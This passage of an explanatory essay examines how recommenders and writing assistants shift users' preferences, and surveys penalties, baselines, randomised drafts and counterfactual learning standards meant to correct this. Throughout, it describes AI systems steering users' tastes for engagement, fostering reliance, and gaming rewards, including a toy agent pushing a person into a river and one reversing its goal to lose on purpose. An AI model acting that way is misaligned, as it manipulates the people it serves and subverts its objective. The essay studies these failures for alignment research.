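To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have it pick a slate. They then sample the user's choice from the network's prediction, add the slate and choice to the history, and repeat. Running this simulation many times gives a distribution of future preferences under the new recommender without deploying it. The forecast is more trustworthy if the logs come from a variety of older recommenders.

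### The baselines and the penalty

The developer also needs a "safe" preference trajectory for comparison, and Carroll and colleagues propose two. The simpler one holds the user's preferences at their initial state, u₀, and treats any departure as suspect. The other is the "natural" shift, which is how the preferences would have changed without the system's influence. Ideally, this would be how preferences change in a user who can see and weigh all the available content. No data on such users exist, so the researchers approximate the natural shift with a recommender that fills its slates at random.

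The distance between the induced preferences and the safe ones is

D = Σₜ E[uₜ·xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ·xₜ],

where xₜ is the item that the user picks under the recommender being tested. Suppose a recommender turns a fan of cooking videos into a fan of gambling videos and then shows gambling. The user now values the videos highly, but would have valued them little under the old preferences, so D is large.

Subtracting a multiple of D for each baseline from engagement, and rescaling, gives the penalised objective

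E[uₜ·xₜ + ν₁·u₀·xₜ + ν₂·uₜʳⁿᵈ·xₜ],

where uʳⁿᵈ stands for the preferences under random slates. In the experiments ν₁ = ν₂ = 1, so the recommender maximises the plain sum of engagement under current, initial and natural preferences. The penalty therefore applies to preferences only through the items. A preference can move a long way at no cost if the items would have suited the baseline equally well.

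### Results with simulated users

Testing the method requires knowing what users really prefer, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and all users' preferences started near 130°. Users tended to adopt preferences that they expected future slates to satisfy. They also chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° and, especially, near 270°. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it had an incentive to move users towards those areas, as the researchers intended.

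They compared a myopic recommender with one trained with reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. In the "oracle" condition, both training and evaluation used the simulator's true preferences. The table gives total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-term | Myopic, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
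| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value to users when judged by their initial preferences. It had concentrated users' preferences in one region of the circle. The myopic recommender pushed preferences towards the same region less strongly, while random slates let them drift towards the opposite region.

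The penalty raised the long-term recommender's summed score from 6.33 to 16.05. This mainly shows that training worked, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. The better evidence for the penalty is that users' preferences stayed visibly closer to both baselines. However, the penalty also reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which the paper describes as a slight fall but few companies would consider small.

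Users' preferences still shifted somewhat under the penalised recommender, which also suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). D is therefore −0.93, and since a distance can't be negative, D is not a true distance.

In practice a developer would have to learn the dynamics from logs. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, then trained recommenders on the network's simulated users. Judged by the true preferences, the penalised system scored 15.52, close to the 16.05 it reached with oracle training. The network's own estimates of the scores were less reliable. For the unpenalised system trained this way, the estimate was 7.17 and the true score was 3.36. Measured by natural preferences, the estimate for that system was 1.48 and the true score was −1.83, so harm looked like benefit. The penalised system's estimated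 score was still much higher, so the estimates would be good enough for choosing between these two, but a developer who released any system above a fixed score could release the harmful one.

### The same penalty for edited drafts

In the email illustration, with a pull of 0.8 and a drift rate of 0.1, the drafts and the writer's style meet at 2.86. The final draft has a gap of 0 when measured against the writer's present preferences and 2.86 when measured against the initial ones.

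A developer who trains by imitation could add this second gap to the loss and minimise

(m − edit)² + ν·(m − s₀)²,

where s₀ = 0 is the writer's initial style. The best draft is then a weighted average of the edit and s₀, exactly as if a share ν/(1 + ν) of the training data were reference emails from before the assistant arrived, so the drafts and the writer both return to 0.

The penalty can also remove the reward for steering. In the earlier calculation, casual drafts needed 1 unit of editing each, while formal ones needed 2.2 at first and 0.2 once the writer had changed. A formal draft always needs 2.2 units when judged by the writer's initial preferences. If the developer adds the two measures with equal weight, each formal draft totals 2.4 in the long run and each casual one totals 2, so steering doesn't increase the reward over any horizon. If the weight on initial preferences is halved,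 steering does increase the reward, but only after 100 drafts instead of 23.

This calculation fails if the assistant can raise the pull so much that even a writer who still prefers 0 edits a formal draft less than a casual one. The formal draft then scores better on both measures, and the penalty makes no difference. So the penalty should use the gap between the draft and the writer's style, which is 10 however strong the pull is. Carroll and colleagues' version works this way because it computes an item's value from preferences rather than clicks.

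### What could replace the random recommender

A recommender chooses among existing items, so picking at random is a fairly natural way to remove its influence. The result still depends on the catalogue, because if most of the films in it are action films, most random picks will be too.

Random drafts make a much worse baseline. Suppose an assistant drafts emails at formality levels spread evenly from 0 to 10. With a drift rate of 0.1, these drafts, which average 5, would move the writer's style from 0 to about 3.3 after ten emails. That is a larger shift than the one produced by the loop the penalty is meant to correct. The developer also chooses the range of drafts, and so would in effect choose what counts as natural.

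Writing without an assistant is a better candidate for the baseline. People still do it, and no draft influences the result. Unlike a fixed starting point, this baseline can change. If the writer takes a job in a law firm and would have come to write at 4 without the assistant, the natural baseline rises to 4 and the penalty doesn't apply to that change.

Comparing users with people who work unaided has weaknesses too. People working unaided may not produce the text they want, so the baseline should be their preferences, such as which of two finished emails they would choose, rather than what they write. The assistant may also influence those preferences. Someone who never uses it still reads colleagues' assisted emails, and if those emails shift the reader's taste, the comparison will understate the assistant's effect.

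For some purposes, the absence of help is the wrong baseline. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest that an educational system's baseline might be a human tutor. An assistant for language learners could then change their writing as much as a good teacher would. Instead of a penalty, Kanwal and Tran propose a cap on the distance between the user's expected preferences and the baseline at each step, and another on the sum of those distances over time.

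The proposal is a formal sketch without experiments, and its caps need revision. Kanwal and Tran intend the first cap to limit the speed of change, but it limits how far preferences have moved, however slowly. The cap on the sum would eventually rule out any lasting shift. If the writer's style stayed 0.5 above the baseline, that shift would use up a budget of 20 in 40 steps.

### Objections to the penalty

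The most serious objection is that the method also penalises welcome learning. Suppose the writer has moved to the law firm and now wants emails at 4, but the developer still penalises departures from 0 with ν = 1. If we ignore drift, the drafts settle at 0.67 and the edited emails at 1.33. If drafts also shift the writer's style, they will gradually pull it back to 0. Carroll and colleagues concede that a system that tried to keep preferences static would be undesirable, and this is one reason they combine several measures.

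The natural baseline solves the problem of the new job, but not the problem of users learning from the assistant. A writer might discover from the assistant's formal drafts that clients reply sooner to formal messages. The writer wouldn't have learned this without the assistant, so the penalty treats the resulting change in preference like steering. A developer could let users approve such changes, but a steered writer would approve too, because drafts at 2.86 now match their preferences perfectly. Kanwal and Tran's test of "reflective endorsement" has the same weakness, because it uses the user's final preferences to judge the whole history.

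Another of their conditions, that the beliefs behind a preference not become less accurate, helps more. If a user prefers formal emails because they believe clients reply to them sooner, a developer can check that belief. If the user simply likes formality, there is no such belief to check, and the developer still has to decide whether to penalise the preference. In these cases, it is easier to defend flagging unusual shifts for investigation, the more modest use that Carroll and colleagues suggest, than penalising them automatically.

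A second objection is that the user model learns from people whom earlier systems have already influenced. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that predicting forward from such data will miss some harm, because preferences may already be extreme when the prediction starts. They therefore work backwards, using one network to estimate each user's initial preferences from later choices and another to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. This can work if the log reaches back to the user's first contact with the system, but it can't recover what someone preferred before years of using another company's assistant.

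With edits, the estimate also depends on knowing the pull, which takes the place of the choice rule. Suppose a writer edits a draft's formality from 10 down to 8. If the pull is 0.8, the writer's own style is 0. If the developer wrongly assumes a pull of 0.5, the same edit implies a style of 6, and the penalty would then preserve formality that came from the draft. Carroll and colleagues found that they could detect a wrong choice rule because it predicted choices less well. Here both assumptions predict 8 exactly, so only drafts at other levels would reveal the error. For a draft at 5, a pull of 0.8 predicts an edit to 4, while a pull of 0.5 predicts an edit to 5.5.

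Simulating users with language models isn't an easy way around this. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) shows that when researchers give different treatments to two simulated users with identical personas, the model can end up simulating two different people. Even traits that no treatment could alter, such as race, can differ between them. A developer might then mistake these differences for a change in preference caused by the treatment. Specifying the persona more fully reduces the problem. Predicting real people's reactions is also hard. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), language models' predictions of how far a conversation would shift someone's beliefs correlated only moderately with the actual shifts, at about 0.3 to 0.5.

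### Removing the incentive without forbidding the shift

A different approach is to let preferences change but make sure the system gains nothing by changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies this to "delicate state", a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a user's preferences. The system evaluates each action by calculating future reward as if the delicate state had followed a baseline, so any reward the action earns by altering that state doesn't count.

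One of their examples is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. But if the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it still responds to changes it didn't cause.

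Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to set the baseline. The developer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the state normally changes, or freeze the state at its current value. They tried all three in the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives. Each slowed the drift in readers' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But the drift continued, because the simulated readers were designed to grow more interested in whatever they saw, so even a random recommender changed their interests. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects the system has no incentive to produce are unlikely to do harm.

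This condition matters a great deal in the email illustration. An assistant that calculates every future cost as if the writer's style stayed at 0 has no reason to steer the writer. But once four formal drafts have accidentally moved the writer to 3.4, formal drafts need less editing than casual ones. If the assistant then calculates costs as if the style stayed at 3.4, it keeps drafting formally and the writer drifts on towards 10. A penalty based on initial preferences would bring the writer back. Path-specific objectives also wouldn't change the meeting point at 2.86, because that drift comes from imitation and there is no incentive to remove.

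So the two methods suit different problems. If the concern is that the system will steer the writer's preferences, removing its incentive to do so is the gentler remedy, because it leaves the writer free to change. Drift that occurs without such an incentive requires a method that acts on the shift itself.

Limiting the shift does not remove the incentive to cause it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an assistant that can give either the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more reliant on it. If the assistant's influence is capped, it still has an incentive to build reliance while its influence is below the cap. Resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive, because the assistant no longer has time to make up for what it loses by giving the less useful answer. Kanwal and Tran's caps would presumably share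 this weakness, since an assistant could gain by inducing as much shift as they allow.

*MONA* (2025) keeps some foresight by having the system optimise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's estimate of how far each action improves future prospects. For example, a reviewer could reward an email assistant for a draft that teaches the writer a useful convention, but training would ignore how much the writer edits later. The assistant would then earn reward for steering the writer only if the reviewer approved. A single draft can still fool the reviewer, but *MONA* treats this as the easier problem to fix.

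Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, doubt that any objective avoids the trade-off between permitting bad influence and being too cautious. They compare eight objectives. Judging each moment by the person's preferences at that moment rewards influence, and judging everything by the final preferences rewards it even more. Judging by initial preferences can lock people into them or change people for the worse, as when an assistant helps a man who dreams of being a poet become one, although he will hate the life. Judging by natural preferences, the category in which they place both the 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives, can fail in the same way and leaves no room for improving people's preferences beyond their natural course. Forbidding any departure from that course may leave the system with almost nothing it can do.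 Myopic objectives still reward clickbait, and picking one "correct" set of preferences requires a value judgement. The last objective accepts only behaviour that is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to hold, and in several of their examples only inaction qualifies. The examples are tiny and show only that each failure is possible. But they assume perfect knowledge of how preferences change, so a better user model wouldn't solve the problem.

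### Tests on language models

Nobody appears to have trained a language model with Carroll and colleagues' penalty, or with an equivalent one for edits. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026) reports the nearest experiment. Its system generates several replies to someone seeking support and selects among them with a score that rewards helpfulness and respect for autonomy and penalises dependency and coercion. The system scored 0.25 higher than supervised fine-tuning and 0.07 higher than preference optimisation, but some gain was likely because it selects replies by much the same score. The penalty also depends on the qualities of the reply rather than on a predicted change in what the user wants.

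*RLHS* (2025) fine-tunes advice chatbots on ratings that evaluators give after seeing a simulated outcome of the advice, so that raising false hopes does less to improve the ratings. An email assistant could ask for a rating after the recipient has replied. This would help if a draft had misled the writer about its effect, but it would do little if the writer's taste had changed, because the later rating would reflect the new taste.

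*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) does not need a preference baseline. It trains an assistant to write only the predictable part of a text, such as boilerplate code, and leave the real decisions to the person. The training data uses the longest continuation that is still likely enough under a language model. Handing back control early should leave less of the assistant's style for the user to undo. But a language model's own stylistic habits may also be predictable to it, so a writing assistant trained this way could still fill in a formal greeting as if it were boilerplate.

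Ordinary training is unlikely to penalise the preference shifts a system induces. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model used to train AI assistants by having it choose the best of several answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The preference model sometimes chose an answer that could weaken the user's judgement or control when a better one was available, though it did not strongly favour such answers. The paper argues that ratings of momentary satisfaction may not be enough, and that preference models should explicitly reward empowerment.

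*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India that measured changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour on policy, finance and health. A test of the penalty could use similar measurements before and after weeks of drafting, with one group using an assistant trained with the penalty, another using an ordinary assistant and a third writing alone.

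## Measuring and removing the draft's influence on the data

A single edit isn't enough to determine how much of the text came from the draft, because different combinations of the draft's pull and the editor's own style can produce the same text. Comparing it with the same editor's revision of a second draft, set at a different level, can separate the two influences.

### Randomising the drafts

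In the email illustration, suppose the assistant flips a coin before each email and drafts at either 10 or 4. The drafts at 10 become edits at 8 on average, and the drafts at 4 become edits at 3.2. The drafts differ by 6 and the edits by 4.8, so

a = (8 − 3.2) / (10 − 4) = 0.8.

The writer's own style follows from the formula for an edit:

s = (8 − 0.8 × 10) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.

Choosing the draft level by coin flip matters because drafts at different levels otherwise usually go to different people. Suppose the assistant drafts at 10 for lawyers and 4 for friends, while the writer's own style is 5 for lawyers and 0 for friends. If the true pull is 0.5, the edits land halfway between the writer's style and the draft, at 7.5 and 2. Dividing the difference between the edits (5.5) by the difference between the drafts (6) gives a pull of 0.92, which is too high because the writer already addresses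 lawyers and friends differently.

Psychologists have long measured anchoring this way. Jacowitz and Kahneman asked students to estimate uncertain quantities in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). The details here come from *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the experiment for language models. A calibration group of 53 students estimated 15 quantities without anchors. Another 103 students judged whether each quantity was above or below an anchor, a number from the low or high end of the first group's answers, before estimating it. The anchoring index is the difference between the median estimates after high and low anchors, divided by the difference between the anchors. This is the formula for the pull, with medians in place of averages. Averages suit edits better, because if users leave more than half of all drafts unchanged, the median edit is the draft itself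 and the index is 1, no matter how users edit the rest.

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) cites an index of 0.61 from a study of people, and *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 0.49. Both figures are for numerical estimates. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent figure for a writing assistant's drafts, although Berzak and colleagues came close by randomly assigning annotators to correct the output of different parsers.

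Simulated users are a poor substitute for people in this measurement. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, the language model gpt-oss-120B had a median anchoring index of 0 on general-knowledge questions and 0.90 to 1.01 on questions about invented quantities. It either ignored the anchor or roughly repeated it, whereas people who know something about the answer usually end up in between.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

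The calculation assumes that edits follow a straight line, that both drafts have the same pull, and that the people who receive them are comparable. The table shows what happens in the email example when each assumption fails. The formal draft is always at 10, and the casual one is at 4 unless the table gives another level.

| Case | Edit of formal draft | Edit of casual draft | Estimated pull | Estimated style | True style |
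|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull of 0.8 for both drafts | 8 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer ignores gaps of 3 or less, casual draft at 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| Pull of 0.7 for the formal draft, 0.8 for the casual one | 7 | 3.2 | 0.63 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Average of two different writers | 8.5 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 5 | 3 |

The writer who ignores small gaps leaves the draft at 2 unchanged, so the estimate wrongly puts their style at 2. Drafts at 10 and 4 would have given the right answer, because both are far enough from 0 for the writer to edit them. Adding a third draft at 2 would reveal the problem, because the line through the other two edits predicts that it becomes 1.6, but the writer sends it unchanged. If both drafts are within 3 of the writer's style, the writer changes neither, so the estimated pull is 1 and the formula for s divides zero by zero. An assistant that has settled at 2.62 therefore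 learns nothing from small variations around that level. The developer would have to send this writer drafts that are clearly worse than the current ones.

Unequal pull is harder to detect because an estimated style of 1.8 looks plausible. The pull could be unequal if the two drafts differed in polish as well as formality, so the developer should vary one feature at a time.

In the last row, one writer has a style of 0 and a pull of 0.9, and the other has a style of 6 and a pull of 0.5. Their average style is 3, but the estimate is 5 because the second writer puts five times as much of their own style into each edit. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, but the developer can avoid it by giving each person drafts at both levels and estimating each person's style before averaging.

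A strong pull also magnifies small errors. If chance raised the average edit of the formal drafts from 8 to 8.3, the estimated pull would be 0.85 and the estimated style would be −1.3.

### What a group without the assistant adds

Even a perfect estimate describes only what the writer wants now. In the version of the illustration where the writer's preference drifts, their style is 2.75 after ten rounds of training. Randomised drafts at 10 and 4 would then produce edits at 8.55 and 3.75. These edits correctly give a pull of 0.8 and a style of 2.75, but they don't show that the style was originally 0.

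The developer can detect the shift by randomising which assistant each writer uses, instead of randomising single drafts. Suppose some writers who start at 0 receive ten drafts at 10, and similar writers receive ten at 4. With a drift rate of 0.1, the first group's style moves to 6.5 and the second group's to 2.6. The gap between the two groups is 65% of the gap between their drafts, and the same arithmetic as before gives a starting style of 0.

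*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the social media experiment that Bhat and colleagues later reanalysed, which used a similar design to measure effects on opinions. The 1,506 participants wrote with an assistant favourable to social media, one critical of it, or none. Afterwards, the opinions of those who had used an assistant had moved towards its view. The researchers did not ask the main question straight after the writing task, to make participants less likely to give the answer they thought was wanted.

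Comparing two assistants can't reveal the effect of a trait they share. If both write longer emails than people would write alone, and users come to like long emails, the two groups of users will look the same. Balancing the training data may not remove such a trait. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, trained a phrase-suggestion system on equal numbers of restaurant reviews with each star rating. Judges still found its suggestions for the start of a sentence more positive than what reviewers had written in 164 of 263 cases. Adding a group that writes without any assistant reveals such effects and shows how much styles would have changed anyway. If that group's average score on a measure of style rises from 0 to 1 while the assisted writers' average rises from 0 to 2.75, the assistant accounts for 1.75 of the increase.

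A comparison group that works without AI is expensive, and the people who most need to be in it may refuse to join. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it studied how much AI speeds up programmers. It paid 57 experienced open-source developers $50 an hour and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. More developers than in its previous study declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned without AI. Lower pay probably contributed, since the earlier study had paid $150 an hour. METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was unreliable.

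The same selection would matter in a study of preferences, which METR was not measuring, because the heaviest users may be the people whose preferences have moved most. Randomising by task wouldn't work in such a study, since someone who sees formal drafts for every other email is still exposed to them all week. Randomising by person avoids this problem and stops participants from holding back particular tasks. But METR expects it to discourage even more people from joining and to detect effects less reliably with the same number of participants.

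### Asking users to write first

A developer can ask users to write their own version before they see a draft. The log then contains the unassisted text, the draft and the edit, which is enough to calculate directly how far the draft moved the user's final text towards itself. Writing first removes much of the assistant's convenience, so the developer could reasonably ask for it only on a small random sample of tasks.

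The largest study of this kind is *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph on each one. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of those inputs, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways, even though they had just written their own version. Because everyone wrote first, the study can't show whether people would have edited even less if they hadn't.

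Participants then chose between the two finished paragraphs, which Baumler and colleagues' study of personal style didn't have them do. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. They had already written their own paragraphs, so saving effort doesn't explain the choice. A developer who treated the unassisted text as the ideal would therefore often give people something they liked less.

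Participants preferred the AI version, but most said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme. Readers who didn't know how the paragraphs had been written judged the AI versions clearer, by 9.5 points out of 100, but also more extreme, by 4.5 points. In a follow-up experiment, warnings about such effects changed neither how often people edited nor which version they chose.

Röttger and colleagues then used the unassisted paragraphs to correct the drafts. They trained one reward model to predict how extreme a draft would seem to readers, and another to predict from a writer's list of reasons how extreme that writer's own paragraph would seem. The assistant generated several drafts and showed the one whose predicted extremity was closest to that of the writer's own paragraph. This cut the added extremity by 55%, whereas instructing the assistant to preserve the writer's stance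 had no significant effect. People also preferred the AI version less often, in 49% of cases instead of 59%, probably because the selected drafts also seemed less clear and confident. This is good evidence that unassisted text can help reduce a specific distortion, but a company that judges its assistant by user preference would have little reason to use the method.

The unassisted text can also replace the edit as training data. In PLUME, the test environment built by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, the user and the assistant write separately, and the assistant learns by comparing the two texts. Their method, PROSE, performed better when it compared the user's text with the assistant's own attempt than when it used the user's text alone. A draft can therefore be useful for training even if the user never sees it. The users were simulated, except in an evaluation with 16 people, and the experiments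 did not test whether a model learns more from unassisted text than from edits.

### Recording which words came from the model

Software can record where every word came from. Zhou and Sterman's editor shows generated text in purple and typed text in black. Jakesch and colleagues logged every keystroke, suggestion and acceptance, and how long people paused to consider a suggestion. A developer could use these records to train only on words the user typed, or to give less weight to text the user accepted too quickly to have read.

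These records identify copied words, but a draft can also influence the words people type themselves. A writer who adds a sentence to a formal email will probably make it formal too. *Reactive Writers* found signs of this influence in participants' choice of topics, and Science News Explores reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggestions. The records can also lead a developer to discard too much, since users would have written some of the accepted words anyway. No published experiment appears to compare models trained with and without these records.

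### Giving unedited drafts less weight

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out that an unedited draft may match all of a user's preferences or only 65% of them. In the email illustration, suppose the writer edits only one draft in ten, with a pull of 0.8. Giving the unedited drafts a tenth of the normal weight in imitation brings the average draft after ten rounds down from 8.17 to 3.29. Leaving them out brings it down to 1.07.

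Giving unedited drafts less weight does harm if people left them alone because they liked them. Suppose nine writers in ten want emails at formality 10 and send the drafts unchanged, while the tenth wants 0 and edits them to 8. If the developer ignores unedited drafts and the model can't tell the writers apart, everyone's next draft will be at 8. Randomising the drafts can help the developer decide whether to discount unedited ones. A writer who leaves drafts at both 10 and 4 unchanged reveals little about their preference, but one who accepts 10 and makes 4 more formal probably wants formal emails. There appears to be no direct test of giving unedited drafts less weight.

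### Auditing on unassisted text

A developer can keep training on edits and use unassisted text only to check the result. This avoids the inflated scores that Schroeder and colleagues found when they tested a model against answers it had influenced.

An audit needs far less text than training does. If a writer's unassisted emails have a standard deviation of 2 on the formality scale, the average of 100 emails is accurate to within about 0.4. That would be enough to detect that drafts have settled at 2.62 for a writer whose style is 0, even though the log contains no edits. To detect that the writer's own style has shifted toward the drafts, the developer would also need emails from before the writer began using the assistant, or a comparison group.

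Berzak and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the unassisted work in training data too. Annotators would review the labels on which several parsers agree and do the rest from scratch. They did not test this, but it fits their finding that when both parsers in their study made the same choice, it was often about as good as a human one. The approach is less promising for style, because writing assistants share many habits. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions of the writer in the same directions and by nearly the same amount.

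### Learning that the assistant cannot bias

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two standards for a system that learns what to aim for while it is already acting. Let h be a complete history of the system's actions and observations. A learning process assigns each history a probability for every possible reward function R. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected result

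Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h], summed over all histories h,

is the same for every policy π that the system might follow. It is uninfluenceable if the history serves only as evidence about an environment μ that already determines the right reward function:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. The main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine earns 1.

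- If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals an answer that was already fixed. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chances are 50–50 whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.
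- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child would ask the mother even if doing so cost 1 under either career, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal so that it is rewarded if its side loses. It is still equally likely to want white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

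Training a model to imitate edits fails both tests. In the email example, the model learns to aim for 8 if the draft was at 10, and for 3.2 if the draft was at 4. The expected result depends on what the assistant wrote, so the process is riggable and therefore also influenceable. Repeated training weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it. After ten rounds, the model drafts at 1.07 if it started at 10, and at 0.43 if it started at 4.

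Preference pairs can come closer to the ideal because, under the balance equation of Misra and colleagues, the old model's tendencies cancel out of each comparison. This still requires logs that cover the relevant drafts and user preferences that stay fixed.

Randomised drafts restore both properties under similar conditions. If the pull is linear and constant and the writer's preference can't change, the corrected estimate is 0, apart from sampling error, whatever drafts the assistant produced. Without the correction, a developer who randomised between drafts at 10 and 4 and imitated the average edit would aim for 5.6. If drafts can change the writer's preference, both properties fail again. At a drift rate of 0.1, ten drafts at 10 leave that preference at 6.5, while ten at 0 leave it at 0, and the corrected estimate follows it in each case.

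Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on a counterfactual. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write the note itself, but it would gain nothing by doing so if its instructions referred to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. A writing assistant would similarly learn from what the user would have wanted without the assistant. A comparison group can estimate this for similar people on average, but not for each individual.

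Neither property guarantees a good objective. A developer could fix the reward in advance as "the user makes few edits". The process is then uninfluenceable because there is nothing left to learn, but the assistant can still increase its reward by making its drafts harder to edit or by changing what the user likes.

The standards also limit how much users can correct the system. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even a setting that lets the writer ask for more formal drafts would count as riggable, because earlier formal drafts might have prompted the request.
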